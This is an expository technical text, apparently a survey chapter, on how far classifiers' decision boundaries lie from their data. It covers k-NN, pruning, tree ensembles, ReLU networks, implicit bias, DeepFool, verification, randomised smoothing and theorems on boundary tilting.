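A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier takes a majority vote among the k closest training points. The vote is meant to let correct labels outvote a wrong one, which works only if enough correctly labelled points are nearby. With E in the training set and k = 3, the three nearest points to A are A itself, E and B, so the classifier labels even A negative. The query z also becomes negative at k = 3, and does so without E, because its three nearest neighbours among the original four points are A, B and D.

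Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied what happens as the number of training points n goes to infinity. Their first theorem keeps k fixed and makes three assumptions about an input x:

- The inputs follow a distribution with a density, and x lies in its support.
- The probability of a positive label at x is strictly between 0 and 1, because of label noise or overlapping classes.
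- This probability varies continuously near x.

The boundary distance of x then converges in probability to 0.

The proof relies on clusters of both labels occurring close to x. With enough data, any small ball around x contains many separate smaller balls, each with at least k training points. The probability that the k nearest neighbours of a smaller ball's centre all have the rarer label is low but never falls below a fixed positive value. With 10% label noise and k = 3, it is 1 in 1,000, so the chance of at least one such cluster among 5,000 smaller balls is above 99%. Clusters of the common label also occur, and the decision boundary must pass between the two kinds of cluster.

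The two overlapping normal classes from the first section meet these conditions everywhere. An input at x = 3 is 3 away from the Bayes boundary at 0, and only about 1 case in 400 at that point is negative. Its distance from the 1-NN boundary still tends to 0 as the training set grows, though the set may have to be enormous before this is noticeable. Accuracy does not collapse like this. If every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the error of 1-NN against such labels tends to 18%, compared with 10% for the Bayes classifier. Where the label is certain throughout a neighbourhood of x, the boundary does not approach x in this way, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri show that k-NN can be both accurate and robust there.

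Their result for growing k requires k to be at least a constant times √(dn log n)/Δ, where d is the number of coordinates and Δ is a margin that may shrink to 0 as n grows. A further term under the root depends on the permitted chance of failure. The result applies to an input x and every point within a distance r of it. Each of these points has a neighbourhood just large enough to hold slightly more than k/n of the probability. If the chance of a positive label is above ½ + Δ throughout all these neighbourhoods, or below ½ − Δ throughout all of them, then with high probability the k-NN boundary is at least r from x.

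This holds because, with so many neighbours, the share of positive votes is close to its expected value at all inputs simultaneously. Given suitable continuity, as n grows and the neighbourhoods shrink, the set of inputs the theorem covers approaches the set of inputs at least r from the Bayes classifier's boundary. A large k does not help if the Bayes boundary itself passes close to the data.

The required k is very large. For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, √(dn log n) is about 22,700 even before multiplying by the constant and dividing by Δ. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider values of this order too high to use, and they leave open what happens when k grows with n but more slowly than √(dn log n).

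Exact calculation does not settle the matter for realistic training sets, because the number of cases explodes. Each set of k training points can have its own region, and 2,000 points contain 1.3 billion sets of three. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore computed only bounds for larger k, on a task of telling the digits 0 and 8 apart:

| k | Lower bound on mean l2 distance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
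| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

The true mean could rise or fall with k, since both trends fit between the bounds, so whether a moderate k moves the boundary away from inputs at realistic sample sizes remains open. The rising upper bound may partly reflect a search that gets worse as k grows. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, show how much a better search can lower the estimate. On the digits 3 and 5 with k = 3, the mean length of the perturbations that changed the label fell from 3.91 with their earlier attack to 2.97 with an improved one. The exact value for k = 1 was 2.48. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) proposes a geometric search that expands outward from the input.

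### Removing close opposing points

Another option is to change the training data and keep k small. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, propose adversarial pruning, which removes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. Every remaining point is then at least r from the 1-NN boundary. A new input at distance s from the nearest remaining point is at least r − s from the boundary, so the guarantee weakens as s grows and disappears at s = r.

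To choose which points to remove, the method finds every pair of points that have different labels and are too close together, then looks for the smallest set containing at least one point from each pair. With two classes, a fast matching algorithm solves this exactly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

This procedure does not identify which label is wrong. Among the five example points with r = 0.75, the only conflict is between A and E, and removing either one resolves it. With r = 1.05, A also conflicts with B. Removing A alone resolves both conflicts, so the method deletes the correctly labeled point and keeps the mislabeled one, and z becomes negative.

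Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had already considered keeping the largest well-separated subset, but rejected it as unstable even for large n. Their version first keeps points whose label agrees with a clear majority of their neighbours, if nearby points get the same confident label, and prunes only among the rest. Its robustness approaches that of the Bayes classifier. Yang and colleagues object that the Bayes classifier may itself have a boundary close to the data. They define the r-optimal classifier, which maximises the probability that an input is correctly classified and at least r from the boundary, and present pruning as a way to approximate it from limited data. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later added formal guarantees of convergence toward this classifier.

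In experiments on nine two-class data sets with r = 0.3, Yang and colleagues found that pruning multiplied the mean l-infinity boundary distance of 1-NN by between 1.19 and 4.69. Pruning matched the method of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri on four data sets and gave larger distances on the other five. Adversarial training reduced the distance on eight of the nine. The distances are exact, but each mean includes only test inputs that the classifier got right, so it leaves out any that pruning caused the classifier to misclassify.

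### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of threshold tests on single coordinates, such as "x₁ < 1". Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a label. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the boundary lies where boxes with different labels meet. For a single tree, the exact distance from an input to the boundary is the distance to the nearest box with a different label, which is easy to compute.

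Training is usually greedy, choosing at each step the test that leaves the labels in the two resulting groups least mixed. On the four points, with the common Gini measure of mixing and thresholds midway between neighbouring values, three first tests tie for best: x₁ < 1, x₁ < 3 and x₂ < 3.5. All three lead to trees that classify the training points correctly and put z on the positive side, 0.2 from the boundary, but the trees classify some other points differently.

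A small change in the data can therefore make the tree's boundary jump. Duplicating the positive point C makes x₁ < 3 the best first test, and the finished tree labels (2, 3) negative. Duplicating the negative point D instead makes x₂ < 3.5 the best first test, and the finished tree labels (2, 3) positive. In both cases, (2, 3) gets the label opposite to that of the duplicated point. Duplicating a point would not move the 1-NN boundary.

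Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, so changing a split in one tree alters only part of the total. The label changes only where the total was already close to a tie. However, each combination of one leaf from every tree may define its own box. Yang and colleagues put the maximum number of boxes at Lᵀ for T trees with L leaves each, which is 10⁸⁰ for 80 trees with ten leaves each.

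*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding the exact distance to a tree ensemble's decision boundary is NP-hard. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Each of the m clauses becomes a small tree that outputs +1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The outputs add up to m if every clause holds, and to −1 or less if any clause is false. Finding any input with a positive total therefore solves the 3-SAT problem, and finding the nearest such input is at least as hard.

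This is a worst-case result, and the search is easier for many trained ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues rewrote it as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and solved it for 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. Their boosted trees and random forest had test errors of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but changing their predictions took smaller perturbations than for any of the other models compared, in all four norms. The distances for the linear classifiers were exact, but those for the neural network and the Gaussian-kernel SVM are upper bounds from attacks, so the true gap between these two models and the tree ensembles may be smaller.

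Training a boosted model on images with up to 28 altered pixels increased the number of pixels that had to be altered to change its labels. However, the l2 and l-infinity distances found for changing a label were shorter than before this training.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes tree ensembles as the preferred choice for tabular data. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that exact robustness checks are generally possible for decision trees, although they require a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

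## Deep networks: what can be derived and what must be estimated

A neural network computes its scores in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network this function is max(0, s), which replaces negative values with 0. One can work out the decision boundary of a very small ReLU network on paper. For larger ones, researchers usually have to estimate boundary distances or prove bounds on them.

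### Flat pieces joined at bends

A neuron is active at an input if its sum is positive. As long as the same neurons stay active, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the scores are linear functions of the input. The inputs that share a pattern of active neurons form a linear region. If the scores of two classes tie within a region, they normally tie along a flat surface. The decision boundary of a ReLU network therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where the boundary passes from one region to the next.

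The following network has two inputs and two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1

It outputs "positive" when f(x) exceeds 0. Each quadrant of the plane is a linear region.

| Region | Score | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1 | vertical line down from (1, 0) |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ − 1 | horizontal line left from (0, 1) |
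| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −1 | none |

The query q = (0.5, −0.1) has a score of −0.5. It is 0.424 from the sloping segment, 0.5 from the vertical line and 1.21 from the horizontal one, so its boundary distance is 0.424. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, 0.2), which is in a different linear region from q.

*Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) gives a formula for the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region. The formula divides the absolute value of each neuron's sum by the length of that sum's gradient, the vector of its rates of change with respect to the input coordinates. The smallest ratio is the distance. For q the ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, so the network is exactly linear within 0.1 of q. No tie occurs in that range, so the decision boundary is at least 0.1 away.

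In a large network, this radius is usually tiny. Tiwari and Konidaris cite a result by Hanin and Rolnick that in networks with random weights, the average distance to the edge of a region is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick also found constants of proportionality close to 1 throughout training. For inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, a network with 10,000 neurons may therefore be exactly linear only within about 0.0001 of a typical input.

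### A flat boundary among learned features

The outputs of a network's last hidden layer are its learned features, and the final layer is a linear classifier on them. In the small example, the features are h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and the boundary is the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1. The query q has features (0.5, 0), and its distance from that line in feature space is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354.

This distance gives a lower bound on the boundary distance in the input space only if there is a limit on how much the features can change for a given change in the input. If moving an input by some distance changes its features by at most L times that distance, then the boundary distance is at least the feature distance divided by L. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. In the example, L is 1 because ReLU never enlarges a difference, so q is at least 0.354 from the boundary.

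Depth can make L very large. If each of ten layers can double a difference, together they may multiply it by as much as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A feature distance of 1 then guarantees only that the input distance is at least about 0.001. The actual distance may be much larger, because there may be no single perturbation that every layer doubles.

Limiting each layer's weights does not always keep a network's Lipschitz constant small. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) construct networks whose weights never enlarge a difference, but whose Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth because of batch normalisation. This step rescales each feature according to its values across a batch of examples. With a suitable final layer, an input keeps a score margin of constant size while its distance to the boundary shrinks exponentially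 with depth.

The construction describes a worst case. In experiments by Soleymani and colleagues, random pairs of nearby inputs showed almost no growth with depth. The theorem also does not apply directly to networks in use, because it treats a whole batch as each "input", whereas those networks normally apply fixed normalising constants from training. Soleymani and colleagues did find that a 56-layer image network tolerated noise that preserved certain row and column patterns of the image better than noise of the same energy that introduced new ones. This fits their explanation, but it is weak evidence about the cause because they varied the noise and not the normalisation.

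### Which boundary training selects

Many parameter settings can classify the same training data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Its tendency to favour some settings over others that fit equally well is called its implicit bias.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data with the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·score)), the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin SVM solution. The weights keep growing even after every training point is on the correct side of the boundary, because the loss never reaches 0.

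As the weights grow, the points with the smallest score margins dominate the updates. In the four-point example, the SVM weights give A a score margin of 1 and C a margin of 1.5. Multiplying the weights by 10 raises these margins to 10 and 15, and A's coefficient in each update is then about e⁵ ≈ 148 times C's. C's influence fades as the weights grow, which matches its multiplier of 0 in the SVM. If b is the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1, the limiting boundary for the four points is again 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.

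For many neural networks, a similar theorem applies to a different margin. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by α multiplies its score by αᴸ for some fixed exponent L (unrelated to the Lipschitz constant). A two-layer ReLU network with no constant in its output layer is homogeneous with L = 2. Because larger parameters inflate the scores without moving the boundary, a meaningful score margin has to correct for their size. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual definition:

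normalised margin = smallest value of y·score over the training points, after dividing the parameter vector θ by its length |θ|

The main theorem is due to Lyu and Li, with further work by Ji and Telgarsky. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate it for gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the logistic loss is low enough that every training point is correctly classified, the direction of θ converges to one that satisfies the Kuhn–Tucker conditions of this problem:

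minimise ½|θ|² subject to y·score ≥ 1 for every training point

Satisfying these conditions does not guarantee a minimum, not even a local one.

The problem resembles the SVM's but has a different geometric meaning. In a linear classifier, |w| is also the fastest rate at which the score can change as the input moves, so a short w puts the boundary far from the training points. In a network, θ contains the parameters of every layer, and its length does not determine this rate. A large normalised margin therefore does not imply a large boundary distance.

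### A larger score margin with a closer boundary

An example from Vardi and colleagues illustrates the difference. There are d training points, each with d coordinates. Point j has the value √d in coordinate j and 0 everywhere else. Half the points are positive and half negative. Each of the two networks below has one neuron per training point. Its score is the sum of the outputs of the neurons for positive points minus the sum of those for negative points.

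- In the thresholded network, neuron j outputs max(0, 2xⱼ/√d − 1).
- In the unthresholded network, neuron j outputs max(0, xⱼ/√d).

For d = 1,000, a direct calculation gives these values:

| Quantity | Thresholded | Unthresholded |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin at every training point | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 2,004 | 1,001 |
| Distance from a training point to the boundary | 15.8 | 1.41 |

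The unthresholded network has about twice the normalised margin because its scores come from smaller parameters. Shifting weight between the layers to make the parameters as small as possible, without changing the scores, raises the ratio to about 32. However, the unthresholded network's boundary is eleven times closer to the training points.

At a training point in the unthresholded network, the neurons for all other points are inactive, but any increase in their coordinates activates them. Starting from a positive training point, suppose the 500 coordinates that belong to negative points rise by 0.063 each and the point's own coordinate falls from 31.62 to 31.56. Together, these small changes bring the score to 0. In the thresholded network, neurons for the other points stay inactive until their coordinates reach 15.8.

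These networks are built by hand, so they do not establish what training finds.

 Vardi and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about trained networks. It assumes that:

- the m training points all have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, with m at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two of them;
- each class makes up at least a fixed share of the points;
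- the network has two layers, of any width, and satisfies the Kuhn–Tucker conditions above.

A single vector, proportional to the sum of the training points weighted by their labels, then changes the network's prediction on every training point when it is subtracted from the positive points and added to the negative ones. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/m). If m grows in proportion to d, this length stays bounded, even though another network could classify the same data with a boundary distance that grows like √d.

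The proof uses the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which make each neuron's weights a combination of training points, and shows that every training point has a score margin of exactly 1. Moving a positive point against the label-weighted sum raises the input of every neuron that counts towards "negative" and of none that count towards "positive". Many small effects add up, as in the unthresholded network, and the score falls from 1 to −1 or below. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) proves the related result that, under gradient descent with ordinary steps on nearly orthogonal data, all training points end up with the same normalised margin.

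Vardi and colleagues also tested training sets larger than the theorem allows, with up to d^1.5 random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points had score margins within 10% of the smallest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted labels of all these points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made little difference. To get close to the theoretical limit, however, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond the point where training normally stops.

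Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the theorem to new inputs and larger training sets. Their data form k normally distributed clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and k cannot be too large relative to d. If the training set has enough points to cover every cluster, a two-layer network trained by gradient flow classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the labels it gives to almost all of them. The data allow a more distant boundary, since another network of the same type is accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8. When the clusters are compact, 1-NN is also accurate and has boundary distances of order √d.

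Neither theorem covers deeper networks, and photographs do not form nearly orthogonal clusters. Frei and colleagues also assume that every point in a cluster has that cluster's label, which excludes noisy labels. The result depends on the activation function too. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow does find robust classifiers for clustered data when a shallow network uses a polynomial version of ReLU.

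Smorodinsky and colleagues themselves study a case in which the implicit bias favours the best boundary but training approaches it slowly. There is one negative training point at −1 and one positive at +1, and the network has two neurons:

score = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The best boundary is at 0. Late in training, the boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting parameters and is almost never 0. The denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps, so the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks like 1/ln t. If b₁ = b₂ = 0 at the start, the boundary begins at 0 and training first moves it away.

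In over 10% of successful runs, the numerator tends to a value of at least 1. In those runs, the boundary comes within 0.01 of the best position when the denominator reaches about 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps under the logarithmic growth law. Coming within 0.1 requires a denominator of about 10, which is reachable in practice. The slow rate matters for the last few per cent of the boundary distance, but it does not explain why a boundary would pass very close to the data.

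### Estimating the distance from the slope

For a linear classifier, the boundary distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The first-order estimate applies the same formula to a network, as if the network were linear everywhere:

estimated distance = score gap between two classes / length of the gap's gradient

At q, the score is −0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the estimated distance is 0.5, but the true distance is 0.424. The estimate is too large because the gradient at q does not account for the neuron for x₂, which becomes active once x₂ exceeds 0.

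With several classes, the overall estimate is the smallest of the estimates for each rival class. The rival with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. For example, if one rival is behind by 1 with a gradient of length 1, and another is behind by 2 with a gradient of length 4, the estimates are 1 and 0.5.

DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats this calculation. It moves the input to the nearest boundary of the linear approximation, recalculates the scores and gradients there, and continues until the label changes. The total displacement is the perturbation. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, report that DeepFool usually needs about three steps.

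From the input (0.1, 1.4), which has a score of 0.5, the first step goes to (−0.15, 1.15). The neuron for x₁ is now inactive and the score is still 0.15, so a second step leads straight down to (−0.15, 1). The table compares the results with the exact distances. (To change the label and not merely reach a tie, DeepFool has to go slightly further.)

| Input | First-order estimate | DeepFool | True distance |
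|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.424 |
| (0.1, 1.4) | 0.354 | 0.472 | 0.412 |
| (−1, −1) | undefined | no step possible | 2 |

The first-order estimate can be too large or too small, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A successful DeepFool run always gives an upper bound. At (−1, −1) both neurons are inactive and the gradient is 0, so neither method works there. When DeepFool fails on an image, Mickisch and colleagues add random noise and run it again.

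DeepFool stops at the first label change and does not check whether a smaller perturbation would also change the label. Brau and colleagues instead search along a gradient direction for the point where the score gap is 0, and they prove a bound on the error for inputs close enough to the boundary. How close the input must be depends on the first and second derivatives of the scores. The first derivative jumps at the bends of a ReLU network, and such a bend causes the error in both methods at q.

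### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

In principle, one could find the nearest boundary point in each linear region and take the closest, as in the calculation for q. However, n neurons have up to 2ⁿ activity patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons, although not every pattern necessarily occurs.

A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this difficulty in every case. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and Kochenderfer with a proof that checking whether a ReLU network keeps its label within a given distance is NP-complete. A short construction shows why the problem is hard. Like the proof for tree ensembles, it starts from 3-SAT:

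1. Each true-or-false variable i gets one input coordinate xᵢ. One neuron computes max(0, xᵢ), which stands for "true", and another computes max(0, −xᵢ), which stands for "false". At most one of them is positive.
2. For each clause, a neuron in the next layer computes the shortfall max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the outputs for the clause's three terms.
3. The network's score is ½ minus the sum of all shortfalls.

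If some assignment makes every clause true, setting each coordinate to +1 or −1 to match removes every shortfall, so the score is ½. Conversely, if the score is 0 or more, no shortfall exceeds ½, so every clause has at least one term with a positive output. The signs of the coordinates then give an assignment that makes every clause true.

At the origin the score is negative, because every clause has a shortfall of 1. With n variables, the boundary is therefore within √n of the origin exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for computing exact boundary distances would also solve 3-SAT quickly. As with tree ensembles, a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse.

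### What verification proves

Verification means trying to prove that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label of a given input. Given enough time, a complete method finds either a proof or a counterexample. One such method splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are active.

For q and l2 perturbations shorter than 0.424, x₁ stays above 0, so the neuron for x₁ is always active. Only the neuron for x₂ can switch, which leaves two cases:

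- If x₂ ≤ 0, the score is x₁ − 1. Since x₁ stays below 0.925, the score is negative.
- If x₂ > 0, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1. This expression equals −0.6 at q and rises by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so it stays below 0.

Checking all the cases proves that no shorter perturbation reaches the boundary. DeepFool could not prove this because its 0.5 is only an upper bound. If 30 neurons can switch, there may be about a billion cases.

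Incomplete methods save time by calculating a range for each neuron's output without tracking how the outputs depend on one another. For example, the score max(0, x₁ + 1) − max(0, x₁) equals 1 whenever x₁ is at least 0. If x₁ lies between 0 and 1, the first term is between 1 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. Taken separately, these ranges allow any difference from 0 to 2, so the method cannot rule out a tie and fails to prove that the input is safe, even though it is. Splitting on the sign of a neuron's sum, as the verifier β-CROWN does, can tighten such ranges but creates more cases to check.

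In their 2023 review, Brau and colleagues considered complete verification infeasible for typical large networks. They wrote that many incomplete methods work only on simple fully connected networks or relatively small convolutional ones, but that β-CROWN and a method based on dual optimisation scale better. The dual method had verified networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images accurately.

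A successful proof holds for one input, one norm and one maximum perturbation size. It shows that no perturbation within that limit changes the label, but the label may still be wrong.

Some methods estimate a lower bound on the boundary distance from samples, so the bound is not proven. CLEVER samples gradients around an input to estimate how fast the score gap can change, then divides the gap by that rate. Around q, the steepest gradient has length √2, which gives a valid bound of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354. If all the samples had x₂ < 0, the steepest sampled gradient would have length 1, and the resulting estimate of 0.5 would exceed the true distance.

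### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Brau and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues, gets around the difficulty by building a new classifier that is easier to certify. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, classifies many such noisy copies with the original network, and outputs the most common label. With two classes, if the network gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability p > ½, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every l2 perturbation shorter than

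certified radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

The formula follows from the worst possible network with the given p. Moving the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the winning label loses the most probability when its decision region is a half-space with its edge perpendicular to the shift. For that region to contain a share p of the copies, its edge must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. The winning share falls to ½ only when the input reaches the edge, and any other network with the same p keeps its majority for at least that distance. The proof does not use the network's internal structure, so it applies to networks of any size.

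In practice, p must be estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. For the two-neuron example with σ = 0.5, about 74% of the noisy copies of q are negative, so the smoothed classifier also labels q negative, with a certified radius of 0.32. The two classifiers disagree at (0.98, 0). The original network labels this input negative, and the network's boundary is 0.014 away. But about 61% of the noisy copies are positive, so the smoothed classifier labels the input positive, with a certified radius of 0.14.

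## Theorems on how close a boundary must pass to the data

A theorem can set an upper limit on the distance between the data and the decision boundary for a whole family of classifiers, including ones that nobody has trained. Several of these theorems depend on inputs having many coordinates, as photographs do.

### Worst-case and random directions

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 input coordinates, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every coordinate changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the contributions add up and the score falls by 100. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An input with a score of 50 is therefore 0.005 from the boundary in the l-infinity norm, but random changes of 0.01 per coordinate will practically never make it cross.

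Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study the cases between these two extremes. They let an attacker choose the best perturbation within a random subspace that has m of the d dimensions. For a linear classifier, only the part of the weight vector inside the subspace affects the score. Its squared length is about m/d of the whole, which gives

shortest crossing within the subspace ≈ √(d/m) × boundary distance

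For d = 10,000, a perturbation along a single random direction must be about 100 times as long as the shortest one that crosses the boundary. If the attacker can use a random subspace of 100 dimensions, 1% of the total, the perturbation need only be about 10 times as long. The approximation is good for subspaces of many dimensions but rough for a single direction, because a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

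The rule extends to curved boundaries if they are flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure this with the largest ball that fits inside a decision region and touches the boundary at a given point. Let R be the smallest such radius over all boundary points and both regions. The curvature is 1/R, and the theorem requires

boundary distance / R ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

where ζ depends on m and on the permitted chance of failure. For d = 10,000, m = 100 and a 20% chance of failure, R must be at least about 760 times the boundary distance. For a single random direction, it must be about 54 million times the boundary distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may also hold for boundaries that bend more.

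Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image networks, in subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the full space's dimensions. The perturbations they found that crossed the boundary were, on average, 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. They could not estimate R, so the evidence that the boundaries are flat enough is indirect. In two-dimensional slices near randomly chosen images, the boundaries looked almost flat, except where the boundaries with two different classes met.

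### The linear explanation and an objection

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. If a linear score has n weights with an average magnitude of m, changing each coordinate by at most ε can change the score by εmn, which grows with n.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects that the original score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the relative change stays the same. To test this, Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 × 28 pixels and then on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had a test error of 2.7%. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits took perturbations of l2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel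 was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have over 50 times as many pixels.

They also constructed a task with 10,000 pixels where a linear classifier has no small adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black or entirely white. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half. Reaching its boundary means turning the right half grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each.

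The effect of dimension depends on what the extra coordinates contain. Enlarging an image of a digit mostly repeats information, so the difference between the classes grows with the number of pixels. Suppose instead that each coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +μ or −μ, depending on the class. The best linear classifier adds up the coordinates, and its accuracy is 97.7% when μ√d = 2. This requires μ = 0.2 for 100 coordinates but only μ = 0.02 for 10,000. Since changing every coordinate by μ moves an average input to the boundary, the l-infinity distance is ten times smaller in the second case at the same accuracy. The l2 distance is 2 in both cases. High dimension therefore allows tiny changes per coordinate to reach the boundary when many independent coordinates each carry a little evidence for the class.

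### Boundary tilting

An accurate classifier can have a boundary arbitrarily close to the data. Tanay and Griffin give an extreme example, a classifier that separates positive from negative real numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A randomly drawn real number is almost never rational, so the classifier makes practically no errors, yet every input has misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The example illustrates an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy improbable pockets spread densely through the input space, but it does not explain why training would create such pockets.

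Tanay and Griffin propose a mechanism that can bring even a flat boundary close to the data. Images occupy a thin surface in pixel space, and a boundary can separate the classes on that surface while tilting so far that it stays close to the surface everywhere. Suppose the classes lie at x₁ = +1 and x₁ = −1, and x₂ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The upright boundary x₁ = 0 is at a distance of 1 from the point (1, 0). The tilted boundary x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 labels practically every input as the upright one does, because 100x₂ has a standard deviation of just 0.1, but its distance from (1, 0) is about 0.01. The shortest crossing changes x₂ by about ten times its standard deviation, so it leads away from the surface.

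Such a tilt barely changes test accuracy, but training can produce one when it helps fit individual training points. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white task's images with pure noise, which made 2.5% the lowest achievable error rate on new data. An SVM with suitable regularisation had a training error of 2.2%, and its weight vector was about 3 degrees from the line joining the class means. Without regularisation, the training error fell to 0 and the angle rose to about 87 degrees. If the boundary passes midway between the class means, a tilt of 87 degrees reduces their distance from it to about a twentieth of the distance with no tilt. The perturbations that crossed this boundary were barely visible and looked like noise.

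Regularisation prevents tilting only if it penalises large weights on the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction before training a regularised SVM. The SVM reached a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its labels, because rescaling had greatly magnified directions in which the images hardly varied.

These experiments used linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that deep networks overfit through a non-linear form of tilting. Overfitting to wrong labels cannot be the only cause of close boundaries, because the theorem by Frei and colleagues on two-layer networks assumes that every label is correct.

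### Classifiers too inflexible for the task

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, offer a different explanation: the classifier may be too simple to use the feature that really distinguishes the classes. For a linear classifier, the argument is short. If two equally common classes have means μ₊ and μ₋ and the classifier makes no errors, its average boundary distance is

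w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2|w|) ≤ ½|μ₊ − μ₋|

The constant b cancels because the classes are equally common. If the class means are close together, every accurate linear classifier has a boundary close to the data, however it was trained. With b = 0, allowing errors raises the limit by at most twice the error rate times the length of the longest possible input.

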